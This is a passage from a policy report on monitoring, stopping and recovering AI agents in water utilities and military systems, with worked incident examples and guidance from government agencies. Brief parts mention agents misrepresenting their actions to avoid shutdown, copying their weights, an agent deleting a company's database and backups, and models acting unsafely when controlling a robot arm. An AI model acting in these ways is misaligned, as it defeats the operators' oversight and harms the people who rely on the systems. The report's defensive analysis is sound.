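Other designs put agents closer to control but check or restrict their actions. In *Neuro-Agentic Control* (2026), a language model for water treatment can propose only how much to drain from a tank and for how long. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) describes an external validator that checks every proposal before any equipment moves. In *Grid-Agent* (2025), a second agent validates a plan only after it has run in a sandbox. That order works in a simulated grid, but on a real one the damage might happen before the check.

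Xia's results give the best evidence on whether an agent's own caution can replace an enforced check. A simple script that relied on the falsified data carried out every unsafe request. The Claude models usually checked the independent meters without being told to, and they caused violations only when a note discouraged checking or the network records were wrong. Across all these conditions, they caused eight violations without an enforced check and one with it. Putting the checking rules in the prompt made no statistically significant difference.

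In a further experiment, Xia let two of the models call the independent gate as a tool. The models called it in 93% to 100% of runs even when it was optional. Making it mandatory did not reduce their violations, almost all of which came from the gate's own errors. But a script that never called the gate caused 72 violations when the gate was optional and none when it was mandatory, although the mandatory gate also blocked all the script's safe requests. Operators therefore have good reason to make the gate mandatory if they cannot be sure that an agent will always call it.

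The models' caution also left about a quarter to a third of the safe solar power unused. The simple script, with the independent gate enforced, released 96% of the safe power but caused slightly more violations. These results come from one network and one family of models, so another utility could see a different balance between power released and violations.

A model's answers about safety can be a poor guide to how it acts when it controls equipment. *SayDo* (2026) compared six models on hazardous tasks with a simulated robot arm. The models chose the unsafe action in 14% of cases when asked what an imagined robot should do, but carried it out in 47% when they controlled the arm. Three models with publicly available weights accounted for the increase. One of them, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, went from 2% to 80%, while the closed models showed no measurable increase. These results may not apply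 directly to a water plant, but a utility should still ask a vendor for tests in which the model issues commands rather than only answering questions.

Testing an agent on physical equipment can damage it. The same survey of physical agents describes researchers who stopped testing on a real robot after unsafe actions damaged the hardware. In July 2026, the U.S. Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) announced Stormbreaker, a testbed for language models and agents in power systems and OT. Its users can change one component at a time, such as the instructions or the tools, or make a scenario harder until the model fails. The announcement includes no results. A utility could apply the same method to a simulated tank by delaying the agent's data by 10 seconds, then 30, then 60, and recording the delay at which the monitor first has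 to take over.

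## Detecting, stopping and recovering from agent failures

An agent that works with records is harder to monitor than a storage tank, where the monitor only has to track the water level. A wrong entry can look just like a correct one, and the harm may come hours later in another part of the organisation.

An agent might update the water utility's asset register by reading scanned tables from a contractor's inspection reports and recording how many turns it takes to close each valve. If the register lists 14 turns for a valve that needs 20, a crew may stop while the valve is still partly open, then cut into a pressurised main.

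One Tuesday the contractor switches to a new layout, and from 1 pm the agent gives each valve the turn count from the row below, making 10 entries a minute. At 3.50 pm a crew phones to report that a valve took six more turns than the register showed. A records clerk investigates and stops the agent at 4 pm, after 1,800 entries. Of these, 720 are wrong. The other 1,080 are correct by chance, because neighbouring valves are often the same size.

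The earlier safeguards blocked nothing because the agent had permission for every entry, used only approved connections and stayed within the normal range of values.

### How speed turns into harm

The amount of work to check afterwards follows from a simple relation:

actions before a halt = action rate × (time to detect + time to stop)

On that Tuesday, the utility had 10 × (170 + 10) = 1,800 entries to check. If it had detected the error and stopped the agent within 30 minutes, it would have had 300. At two minutes each, checking them would have taken 10 hours instead of 60.

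| Arrangement | Entries a minute | Minutes to detect | Minutes to stop | Entries to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As it happened | 10 | 170 | 10 | 1,800 |
| Faster stop only | 10 | 170 | 1 | 1,710 |
| Faster detection only | 10 | 5 | 10 | 150 |
| Faster detection and stop | 10 | 5 | 1 | 60 |
| Slower agent only | 2 | 170 | 10 | 360 |

Stopping the agent faster makes little difference unless errors are also detected quickly. Slowing the agent helps even if nobody notices the error for hours, but the same 1,800 entries would take 15 hours. That is acceptable for a register but not for fault reports during a storm. If three districts run the same agent on the same contractor's reports, all these counts triple.

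The formula only counts actions, although a single bad entry can do more harm than a thousand others. It still shows why a fast agent needs an automatic stop. According to MeriTalk, participants at a NIST workshop in May 2026 warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond.

### The ten practices of October 2026

Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025), in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, set out NIST's general advice on responding to incidents. NIST, the NSA and CISA built their ten voluntary practices on it. National Law Review describes them in five stages:

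| Stage | Practice | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls | Minimal access, single-use environments and a fast way to block or end an agent's activity |
| Prepare | 2. Organisational readiness | Severity scores, drills, outside auditors and a risk assessment that leaders accept before work starts |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring | A defined scope for each agent, and monitoring of the model, the software around it, the host and the network |
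| Detect | 4. Reliable monitors | Attacks by testers on the monitors themselves, and logs that agents cannot alter |
| Respond | 5. Evidence | Time-stamped records that let investigators reconstruct what the agent did, including refused actions |
| Respond | 6. Shutdown | An automatic halt, a pause for similar agents and the withdrawal of credentials |
| Recover | 7. Verified containment | A rebuild from checked copies, and proof that the controls work before a restart |
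| Report | 8. Affected parties | Notice to everyone whose systems the agent compromised, with timelines and transcripts |
| Report | 9. Government | Reports that the law requires, then voluntary ones to NIST and the NSA |
| Report | 10. The public | Details shared where appropriate, as early as feasible |

Some measures apply only to AI developers, the main audience of the practices. For example, developers should watch for an agent copying its model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and avoid recovery procedures that teach a model in training to repeat unwanted behaviour or hide it better. A utility that rents a model has no access to the weights and does no training.

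The register error is probably not a control incident as the agencies define it, because the agent stayed within its limits, but most of the response would be the same. The larger gap for a utility is in the recovery stage, which deals mainly with the agent and its environment, so the utility needs its own plan for correcting the records and dealing with any actions people took because of the errors.

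Practice 1 also includes having people and AI systems test the controls. The Vanguard USA quotes the condition that organisations should use AI testers only where out-of-scope actions "could not result in harm to critical systems". For a utility, that means running them on a test copy of its systems.

### Detecting the error

Four kinds of record would have helped the clerk that afternoon:

| Record | What it shows |
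|---|---|
| Tool calls, with old and new values | About 40% of entries change a valve's turn count, compared with 2% in an ordinary run |
| Data the agent read | Every changed count comes from a report in the new layout |
| Refused actions | The last valve on each page has no row below it, so the agent submits a blank and the register refuses it |
| Permission changes | There are none, which makes a hijacked account less likely |

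Refusals are the earliest sign of an agent failure. With 25 valves on a page, the first refusal comes within three minutes. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend prioritising reviews of cases in which a guardrail blocks an agent or a person refuses its request.

They also recommend using rules or baselines of normal behaviour to pause an agent. A simple rule would work here because a turn count is a physical property of a valve and rarely changes. After every 50 entries, software would count how many changed the old value and pause the agent if more than five did. The first 50 entries on Tuesday would include about 20 changes, so the rule would pause the agent after five minutes. If changes occur independently, it would also interrupt about one ordinary run in 60. A real programme to replace valves would trigger it too, and a clerk would then have to let the agent continue.

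The agent's own report would not help, because the misreading that produced the wrong counts would also make them look right to the agent. It might read "1,800 valves updated, no errors". ASD's ACSC and its co-authors warn that agents may also misrepresent their actions to avoid a shutdown. They recommend several independent monitoring systems that compare agents' reports with system logs. In TechRadar, Mitiga's co-founder advises companies to treat an agent's account of its actions as an unverified claim and to rely on the log of the system it acted on. If a vendor hosts the agent, the vendor holds the record of the agent's steps, but the customer still has the logs from its own systems.

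He also criticises the October practices because their monitoring layers omit identity, meaning the accounts and tokens a deployed agent uses. His company sells security services, but the gap is real for an operator. In this case, however, even identity logs would show only a valid account doing permitted work. To find the error, an operator would need the register's own history of old and new values.

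Other alarms would not go off either. The October practices include canaries, which are decoys, such as a false password, that no agent has a reason to use. They expose an agent that leaves its permitted area, but this one never did. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend flagging differences between an agent's stated intentions and its behaviour, but this agent intended to update turn counts and did so. A better check would be to include a test page in every batch, listing ten valves of different sizes whose turn counts staff have measured themselves.

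All these signs can be hard to find in a long log. If the software writes 20 lines for each entry, including the scanned text and the model's reasoning, it produces 36,000 lines in the afternoon. A clerk reading one line a second would need ten hours to read them, and only about 75 lines, or 0.2%, would record refusals. ASD's ACSC and its co-authors note that such logs are often repetitive and loosely structured. The utility could keep a short log of changed values, refusals and permission changes for the alarms and the clerk to use, and store the full log for investigators.

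### Stopping the agent

At 4 pm the clerk needs a written procedure that she can carry out without the vendor's help:

1. Withdraw the agent's permission to write, at the central policy service.
2. Revoke its tokens and keys, and any rights it has delegated to other agents.
3. Cancel its waiting jobs and freeze its sandbox without deleting it.
4. Pause similar agents.
5. Stop the register from sending new data to the crews' tablets, and phone every crew that is working on an affected valve.

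Closing the agent's program would not be enough, because another server might pick up the waiting jobs and a sub-agent might carry on with its share. ExecutiveGov's account of the NIST workshop includes a related warning that isolating one host may not stop an agent with access to several tools and services. Participants wanted more attention to containing agents through their authorisations. Even after an authorisation is withdrawn, a token that stays valid for five minutes would allow 50 more entries, so the register should check each token against a list of revoked ones.

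Withdrawing only the agent's permission to write lets staff keep using it to search the register. If the clerk suspects that an attacker controls the agent, she should cut off all its access, because an attacker can also do harm with permission to read.

In step 4, "similar" can mean the same model, instructions, tools or source of data. Here the source matters most, because an agent in the next district may use a different model and still misread the same contractor's tables. To find such agents quickly, the utility needs an up-to-date list of its agents and the data each one reads.

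Saul (2026), who manages the AWS team that helps customers respond to incidents, recommends preparing such a list in advance. He also recommends a decision tree that covers what an organisation can isolate without breaking production and the consequences of doing nothing. The clerk can stop the register agent at any hour, since a day's delay does little harm. An agent that processes fault reports should stop only when a dispatcher is ready to take over, unless the agent is doing immediate harm. An agent that controls equipment may need to hand over to a trusted controller before it stops.

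A sudden halt can leave work half finished. For example, recording a valve replacement in the register takes two entries, one to retire the old valve and one to add the new one. If the agent stops between them, the valve disappears from the map. The register can prevent this by accepting both entries together or neither.

The agent should also stop when nobody can watch it. According to The Vanguard USA, the October practices call for shutdown policies that cover monitor outages and tampering as well as unintended activity. The drawback is that a failed log server halts every agent that depends on it.

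### Keeping the evidence

Correcting the register can destroy evidence about the cause of the failure, so the clerk should first save a copy of the register as it stands, along with the contractor's pages, the agent's instructions and memory, the model version and the logs. This takes minutes if the software does it automatically. The sandbox needs to be frozen because a single-use environment normally deletes itself when the job ends.

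The vendor holds part of the evidence, so the contract should require it to keep the agent's step-by-step records and to notify the utility of incidents on the vendor's side. Participants in the NIST workshop also called for stronger contract terms on notification and vendors' responsibilities.

According to National Law Review, the practices call for people to verify the key facts, with models from a different family as a further check. At the utility, the clerk could compare ten entries with the scanned pages by eye. If she asked the agent's own model to find the cause, it might misread the table again and report that all the counts were right.

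Organisations also need to keep logs until somebody discovers the problem. Mitiga's co-founder says in TechRadar that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the Medicare breach, and that Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model. An organisation that deleted its logs after 30 days would have had little left to examine in either case. Longer storage increases the privacy risk, because the full log may contain residents' names and telephone numbers. National Law Review advises organisations to reconcile the demand for evidence with their privacy and retention rules before an incident. The utility could keep the short log for a year and the full one for four months.

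### Undoing the effects

ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend being able to roll an agent back to an earlier version when it becomes unpredictable. A rollback on Tuesday would achieve little, because the earlier version would probably misread the new layout too. It would also leave the 720 wrong counts in the register, because rolling back an agent does not undo what it has written.

The clerk could restore the whole register from a copy made just before 1 pm. This would remove all the wrong counts, but also the 140 changes staff made during the afternoon. A selective repair is better. A conventional program goes through the agent's 1,800 entries and restores the old value wherever the agent's value is still in place. If somebody has since edited the record, the program leaves it for the clerk. With 25 such records, she has less than an hour of checking instead of 60 hours. This works only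 if the register has stored every old value and the author of every change.

By then, some of the wrong counts have left the register:

| Class of effect | Example | What the utility needs beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Restorable | Wrong counts in the register and on tablets | Stored old values, and a way to refresh every tablet |
| Correctable at a cost | Twelve work orders with wrong counts, and a crew that must return to a site | A record of who received the data, and authority to cancel work |
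| Irreversible | A worker's injury or the loss of water from a cut main | An independent check, such as a pressure test before anyone cuts the pipe |

An error can move down this table over time. At 1.10 pm, a wrong count is in one database field. At 2.30 pm it is in a printed work order, and by 3.50 pm a crew may be relying on it in a trench, so the clerk phones the crews before she repairs the register.

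### Backups beyond the agent's reach

An AI agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, which provides software to automotive businesses. IT Brew reports that the incident happened in May, after the agent ran into mismatched credentials during a routine task. The only explanation comes from the company's chief executive, who said that the agent had blanket permission to delete data without a user's confirmation. IT Brew does not report where the company kept its backups or how much data it recovered.

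Even with those gaps, the case shows how one permission can make a recoverable loss permanent. If an agent deletes a database but cannot delete the backups, the company loses some hours of work. Backups that the agent's account can also delete protect against a broken disk but not against the agent.

The utility should therefore keep its backups under a separate account, with credentials stored outside the agent's environment. The backup system can fetch data from the register, so the agent's environment never needs a connection to the backups. Some storage also blocks all deletions for a fixed period, even by administrators. This protects against an agent that has found an administrator's password, but the utility has to pay for the space until the period ends. A further copy disconnected from the network would survive a fault in the storage system.

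Backups also have to reach back far enough. If the utility keeps seven daily copies and discovers the wrong turn counts on the eighth day, every copy contains them. Keeping monthly copies for a year would solve this and take little storage, because a register of valves is small. Every few months, staff should restore a copy to a spare computer and time it. Otherwise, they may discover during an emergency that a file is incomplete or that the restore takes two days.

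### Running the service without the agent

The inspection reports keep arriving while the agent is off. At three minutes per valve, a clerk would need 90 hours to enter the reports for 1,800 valves by hand. Perhaps 60 of those valves are on mains where crews will work this week, and she can enter those in three hours. The rest can wait, provided the register marks their counts as unconfirmed.

ASD's ACSC and its partners call this kind of reduced service graceful degradation. The utility could define several levels of it:

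- The agent suggests entries, and a clerk compares each one with the report before saving it.
- The agent is off, and clerks enter only the urgent records.
- The register itself is unavailable, and crews use last week's copy and test the pressure at every site.

The US government's AI Action Plan, quoted in *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), also aims to keep critical services running when AI systems fail. NIST's draft guide *Responding to and Recovering from a Cyber Attack* (2026) similarly argues that manufacturers need a plan to restore operations because layered defences cannot eliminate every cyber risk.

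SANS reports from its survey of industrial control systems that much of the industry still integrates cyber security poorly into continuity and disaster recovery planning. As a result, staff improvise or delay recovery decisions. The survey covers cyber incidents in general, so it doesn't measure readiness for agent failures.

A tabletop exercise, in which managers talk through a failure, takes only an hour or two and often exposes unclear responsibilities. But it will not reveal, for example, that clerks' passwords for a utility's register expired months ago because only the agent uses it now. To find that out, the utility has to switch the agent off for half a day and count how many urgent records the clerks complete.

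A contract with a second AI supplier helps if the first has an outage. It would not have helped on Tuesday, because another model could misread the same tables. The utility also has to test the second model in advance, since switching suppliers changes the agent as much as an upgrade does. The two suppliers may also rely on the same underlying model or cloud provider, in which case one outage could stop both.

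### When the AI service runs out of capacity

An agent can also stop because the utility has used up its quota of tokens. Agents use tokens quickly because they reprocess earlier content at each step. If every step adds 1,000 tokens and the model rereads everything, a task of *n* steps uses 1,000 × *n*(*n* + 1) ÷ 2 tokens. Ten steps use 55,000 tokens and 20 steps use 210,000, almost four times as many.

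Demand may also peak when the service matters most. A utility that normally receives 200 fault reports a day might buy enough tokens for 8,000 reports a month, a third more than it usually needs. A storm that brings 2,000 reports a day would use up the month's quota in four days.

In their October 2026 guidance on token consumption, the cyber security agencies of five countries recommend dividing uses of AI into three tiers. ExecutiveGov reports that cyber defence and incident response form the top tier. Compliance, policy analysis and other core business functions form a monitored middle tier. Routine tasks such as drafting emails form the lowest, which organisations can slow down when demand peaks. The agencies accept that reserving capacity for the top tier costs more, but consider the gain in continuity worth it. A water utility would have good reason to put fault reports in the top tier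 too, at least during a storm.

In a denial-of-tokens attack, attackers deliberately use up the tokens by sending automated prompts until legitimate users are locked out. If the utility's public chatbot shares a quota with its fault-report agent, anyone who floods the chatbot with questions can stop the agent. Separate quotas prevent this. A denial-of-wallet attack instead runs up the bill, for example with queries that make a model process its own output again and again. A spending cap limits the bill, but the service stops once the utility reaches the cap, so the cap should cut off the lowest tier first.

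The agencies suggest sending token counts to the system that collects an organisation's security records, because an unusual spike may mean that someone is stealing data. A spike could also mean that an agent is stuck in a loop. The count would have looked normal on the Tuesday in question, because the agent did the usual amount of work but got it wrong.

Other recommendations include spreading work across several providers and using smaller or locally run models for simpler tasks. A local model can keep working when the internet connection fails, but the utility then has to maintain the hardware. The software should also check the remaining quota before the agent starts a multi-step task, so the quota does not run out halfway.

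### Restarting the agent

By Wednesday the utility has found the cause and corrected the agent's instructions. The October practices call for rebuilding the agent from a verified baseline, meaning checked copies of its components, rather than cleaning up the old installation. For the utility, those components include the sandbox template, instructions, tool settings and allow list. The utility should also ask the vendor to confirm the model version.

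The agent's memory needs particular care because, during the three hours, the agent may have saved a note that turn counts are in the row below. A rebuilt agent that loads this note could make the same mistake. After a suspected hijack, or if the agent went beyond its limits, staff also have to look for new accounts, scheduled jobs and other ways the attacker or agent could regain access.

Next, the utility has to show that its new controls would have caught the incident. National Law Review gives replaying the incident as one way to do this, and for the register agent it takes two separate tests:

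1. The repaired agent processes Tuesday's reports on a copy of the register. Its output can vary, so staff repeat the run 20 times.
2. A program replays Tuesday's recorded entries to the new alarm, without the agent. The alarm should pause the run after 50 entries.

The second test is easy to forget. If the repaired agent now reads the tables correctly, it makes no errors for the alarm to catch, so the first test does not show whether the alarm works.

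Staff should also test errors that differ from Tuesday's. If the agent gave one valve in 20 a wrong count at random, the alarm would still go off, but only after about 370 entries on average. The utility can then decide whether to accept that delay or lower the threshold and get more false alarms.

The logs, the allow list and the stop procedure also need testing. The clerk could halt the agent during a trial run and time how long it keeps making entries afterwards. If the stop takes four minutes instead of one, then at 10 entries a minute the clerk has 30 more entries to check after every failure.

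SANS recommends agreeing in advance on safe states and on who has explicit authority to restore industrial systems. At the utility, the head of records could decide whether to restart the agent, rather than the team that built it, which has an interest in a quick restart. The October practices call for recording the decision and the remaining risk. The agent might only propose entries for the first week, then write two a minute before returning to full speed.

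The utility also has to tell others what happened. The crews and any neighbouring utility that receives copies of the register need the list of wrong counts on Tuesday evening, before the investigation is complete. Local law may require a report to a regulator, particularly if someone was hurt. The contractor's other customers will receive the new layout too, so a warning from the contractor could reach them before their agents process it.

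## Defence systems

The clerk at the water utility was able to reach the register agent and stop it, and a day without it did little harm. A military unit may lose contact with its agent while people depend on the agent's next decision.

ASD's ACSC and its partners name defence alongside critical infrastructure in the first sentence of their May 2026 guidance because agents increasingly support mission-critical work in both. The agencies' own duties are probably another reason. The NSA, part of the US Department of Defense (which now calls itself the Department of War), and ASD, part of Australia's defence portfolio, both help protect military networks.

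### Three military uses of agents

*US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security* (Edwards, 2026) describes the guidance as covering agents in "critical infrastructure and defense environments". That could imply a broader scope than the guidance has, because the agencies cover agents in IT environments and do not discuss weapons. How far their advice applies to a defence system depends on what the system is used for.

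Office and logistics work includes drafting travel orders, tracking spare parts and planning deliveries. It resembles the utility's work orders, so most of the guidance applies directly. But the risks of a task can depend heavily on where it is done. A wrong part number delays a repair at a training base, while near the front it could leave a unit without its only ambulance.

In cyber defence and planning, an agent might disconnect infected computers or summarise intelligence for a commander. This is IT work, so the guidance covers it, but the agencies' rule on suitable tasks would exclude most of it because little of it is low-risk or non-sensitive. The Australian directorate's later advice to start with lower-risk uses is less restrictive.

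In the United States, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 governs functions such as identifying targets and deciding when to fire, but only in weapon systems. An agent on a planning network that ranks possible targets for an officer may therefore fall outside it, even though the officer's decision could send a missile to the wrong building.

### What the US armed forces have announced

ASD's ACSC and its partners name no military deployments in their five countries. US officials have been more specific, though mostly about plans. In June 2026 the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer said his department was building a network of AI agents to give commanders faster access to information. He said human judgement would stay at the centre of every targeting decision, according to a Bloomberg report published by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

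*Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) mentions a plan to put commercial language models such as Grok on classified and unclassified networks. These models become agents only once staff connect them to tools. The U.S. Navy has a strategy to identify promising AI projects and evaluate them rapidly before full-scale use. These statements are evidence of what officials intend, but they don't show how well any agent works.

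Many announcements about military autonomy concern technology other than agentic AI. Project Agincourt, which began in September 2026, is meant to prepare an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the Army's related plans include self-steering boats for resupply. Such boats can work without a language model. The command was still a proposal on 2 December, when *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported new deadlines for the preparations.

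Since 8 September, the department's internal rules have also required its developers to treat AI-generated code as unverified. A person must approve any AI-generated change to security-critical or safety-critical functions. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that teams must also record which models and versions they used.

### How Directive 3000.09 treats failure

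Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. It also covers semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. The latest public version dates from 2023. Unlike the May guidance, the directive is binding within the department.

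Before the US Department of Defense updated its autonomous weapons directive in 2023, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the directive neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a human in the loop. The 2023 text doesn't either. It requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

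The department wants to prevent unintended engagements, in which a weapon uses force against people or objects that its commander or operator did not mean to target. Its definition of failure includes software errors, operators' mistakes, lost communications, jamming, decoys and cyber attacks.

Suppose a commander activates a drone to attack radar vehicles within a 5-by-5-kilometre area for 30 minutes. The directive would apply as follows:

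- Testing: before fielding, testers must try the drone in realistic conditions against an adversary who adapts, for example by using decoys. They also have to look for unexpected behaviour and test again after changes.
- Time and area: the drone must complete its engagement within limits that match the commander's intentions.
- Ending the engagement: if the drone cannot do so, it must stop or get further input from an operator before it continues. If jamming has cut the radio link, it can only stop.
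- Correction: before fielding, testers must show that engineers can reprogram the drone quickly if it behaves in unintended ways.

Testing mainly reduces the likelihood of an unintended engagement. The time and area limits reduce the consequences, because a drone that mistakes a bus for a radar vehicle can do so only inside the area and within the half hour. The department wants both reduced to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". It states that this does not mean minimising risk by never engaging targets.

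Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Some are exempt, such as supervised systems that protect a crewed base from incoming missiles. The deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) and a Harvard law clinic urged the department to limit these waivers and make its reviews transparent.

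The directive does not cover cyber capabilities or unarmed vehicles. A Pentagon official explained in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) that other policies already governed cyber systems. A resupply boat or a network-defence agent can therefore fall outside the directive even if it is too risky to meet the May guidance's low-risk rule.

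On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum ordering the department to rewrite the directive, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* gives the deadline as early September. Senator Ruben Gallego questioned the "compressed" timetable, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). As of early December, the department does not appear to have published a new version. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the existing definitions instead of replacing them.

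### Comparison with containment at a utility

The directive's duties have close counterparts in civil infrastructure:

| Duty under Directive 3000.09 | Closest measure at a utility | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Test against an adversary who adapts | Attacks by the utility's own testers, and trials beside staff | Military testers must allow for an enemy who jams, deceives and changes tactics |
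| Stay within a set time and area | Expiring tokens, allow lists and the tank's maximum level | A weapon that works correctly still destroys something |
| Stop or ask an operator | Stop and refer the case to a person | The operator may be out of reach |
| Show that engineers can reprogram the system quickly | Correct the agent and repair its records | Reprogramming affects only later engagements |

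The directive has no real counterpart to reversibility, one of the three priorities in the May guidance, because nobody can undo a strike. Military containment therefore has to rely more on testing and limits set beforehand. The fixed limits resemble runtime assurance at the storage tank, except that engineers can calculate how fast a tank fills, while no formula predicts how many civilian vehicles will enter an area in the next half hour.

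### Enemies, lost links and secrecy

Utilities face attackers too, but an enemy in war can spend months studying one system and choose when to strike. Good test results become less reliable as the enemy finds new methods. The enemy may also benefit from a failure that does no military damage. Senator Gallego asked the department whether adversaries might deliberately cause or exploit incidents with autonomous weapons to undermine US access to bases and airspace abroad.

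Jamming can prevent a commander from approving each step an agent takes. The commander then has to approve a range of actions in advance or accept that the agent stops when the link fails.

An agent on a classified network has fewer ways to reach outside systems or leak data because the network is separate from the internet, but independent researchers cannot examine its failures the way METR and Redwood Research examined part of the Hugging Face breach. Even unclassified rules can be hard for outsiders to see. In April 2026, for example, the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without publishing it. According to a report carried by NDTV, the new text envisages systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both statements could be true, since the doctrine's chapter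 concerns the future, but outsiders have little way to check.

AI vendors have limited power to act as an outside check. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the June memorandum requires contracts that prevent vendors from disabling or degrading mission-critical systems without federal approval. The military has a sound reason for this, because a vendor's off switch could cut off a system that a unit needs in combat, or an enemy could gain control of the switch. But a vendor that discovers a dangerous fault may have to wait for permission before switching the system off. Earlier in the year, Anthropic refused to drop contract safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded with what the Arms Control Association calls "unprecedented coercive actions".

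Acting too late can also kill. A drone flying at 30 metres a second and first seen 3 kilometres away arrives in 100 seconds. An officer who needs six minutes to review a request to shoot it down would finish more than four minutes after impact.

### A fuel depot that loses contact

A halt can cause harm even in logistics. Suppose a depot holds 20,000 litres of diesel, and an agent plans daily deliveries to four sites that each use 600 litres a day. One is a field hospital with 1,200 litres in its own tank. An officer at headquarters approves every plan, and the depot has drivers but nobody with authority to change a plan. One morning, jamming cuts the link to headquarters. The same day, new casualties double the hospital's use to 1,200 litres a day.

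The link is down, so the agent cannot refer the case to a person as ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend. The commander could instead plan for graceful degradation by approving limits before the operation. If the link fails, the agent may change the plan for three days, but only for the four listed sites, with at most 1,200 litres a day for each site and 3,000 in total. After that, the drivers return to the last approved plan.

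The table assumes that the link stays down and, for the hospital's supply, that the agent makes good decisions:

| Response to the lost link | When the hospital runs out | Most fuel the agent could misdirect in three days |
|---|---|---|
| All deliveries stop | After 1 day | None |
| Drivers repeat the last approved plan | After 2 days | None |
| The agent changes the plan within the limits | After 5 days | 9,000 litres |
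| The agent plans without limits | After more than 7 days | 20,000 litres |

With the limits, the hospital receives all it needs for three days. It then lasts two more days on its own tank and the usual 600 litres a day. If the agent instead misdirects everything it can, the depot still has 11,000 litres, enough for more than four days of normal deliveries.

The enemy can still do harm within these limits. It could forge a message from another site claiming that the site also needs 1,200 litres a day. If the agent acts on the message, the delivery to that site and the normal deliveries to the other three will use up the whole 3,000 litres. The hospital will get no extra fuel and will run out after two days. As a simple precaution, drivers could read the tank gauge before unloading and, if the tank is nearly full, take the surplus to the hospital.

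The enemy can also jam the link, and so choose when it fails. If the agent is set to stop when it loses the link, jamming cuts off the extra fuel. If it is set to carry on without any limits, it will do so just when forged messages are most likely. The commander should therefore choose limits for a lost link that she could accept in the worst conditions, and test them in an exercise by cutting the link without warning.

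This use would not meet the agencies' low-risk rule, because patients' lives depend on it. A sergeant at the depot with authority to change the plan might work better than an agent. The case for an agent is stronger where one depot serves 40 sites whose needs change by the hour.

### Speed and caution in US policy

The Department of War (2026) issued its AI strategy on 9 January, almost four months before the NSA and its partners published their guidance. The strategy opens under the heading "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance". Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) describes the strategy and two accompanying memoranda as an "AI-first" agenda pursued at wartime speed.

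Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, argues that it needs to adopt AI rapidly across its workforce because it has used too little in the past, according to Annett and Giordano. The revised targeting doctrine adds that the pace of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI may require completely autonomous systems. On this view, caution can also lead to deaths, such as those of soldiers who lacked a defence that had worked in tests but was still awaiting approval.

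Under a memorandum of 28 September on counter-drone systems, commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system, and anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that legal reviews of such weapons should take no more than 10 days. The memorandum does not change the existing rules on operational use.

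An agent that misbehaves, or that an enemy has hijacked, can do damage just as quickly. In October the director of the UN's disarmament research institute warned that opaque military AI increases the risk of error and unintended escalation, according to dpa-AFX's *AI On Track To 'crowd Out' Human Decision-making In Warfare*. A mistaken strike could start a wider conflict, and a faster system leaves less time to recognise the mistake.

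The two positions conflict less than they seem to. The counter-drone memorandum shortens paperwork that can take months, but a system approved in days can still have strict limits in combat. The memorandum also allows temporary approvals where tests indicate low or manageable risk, which resembles the phased deployment in the May guidance. The agencies rank their three priorities above efficiency, but shooting down a drone in time is a matter of safety, so their ranking doesn't settle what to do when a delay can kill people.

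The argument that delay helps an enemy is weakest for office work. An enemy gains little if an agent for travel claims arrives three months late, but a hijacked one could expose the movements of thousands of staff. Supporters of rapid adoption could reasonably argue for starting with office work, where staff can learn an agent's faults with the least harm, but the permissions and tests are still needed there.

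When an agent must act quickly, some of the speed can come from preparation. The depot's agent can act at once during the jamming because the commander agreed and tested its limits beforehand. A department in a hurry to field agents may be tempted to cut this preparation first.

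## What containment costs and who bears the risk

A civilian utility has reason to skimp on preparation, because safeguards cost money every year and the failure they guard against may never happen. ASD's ACSC and its partners rank containment above efficiency but do not estimate the cost of containment.

Suppose the water utility's agents draft work orders, schedule pump maintenance and update the asset register, and would save $600,000 a year without containment. These invented figures show how containment could reduce the saving to $350,000:

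| Cost | What the utility pays for | Yearly amount |
|---|---|---|
| Review staff | Two hours of approvals a day at $60 an hour | $44,000 |
| Slower work | Savings lost while actions wait for approval or hit a rate limit | $50,000 |
| Tasks left undone | Work that staff still do because the agents may not | $40,000 |
| Duplicate systems | A test copy of the booking system, a gateway, a log server and separate backups | $60,000 |
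| Old equipment | $200,000 to connect systems that cannot identify an agent, spread over five years | $40,000 |
| Practice and retesting | Drills without the agents, and tests after each model change | $16,000 |

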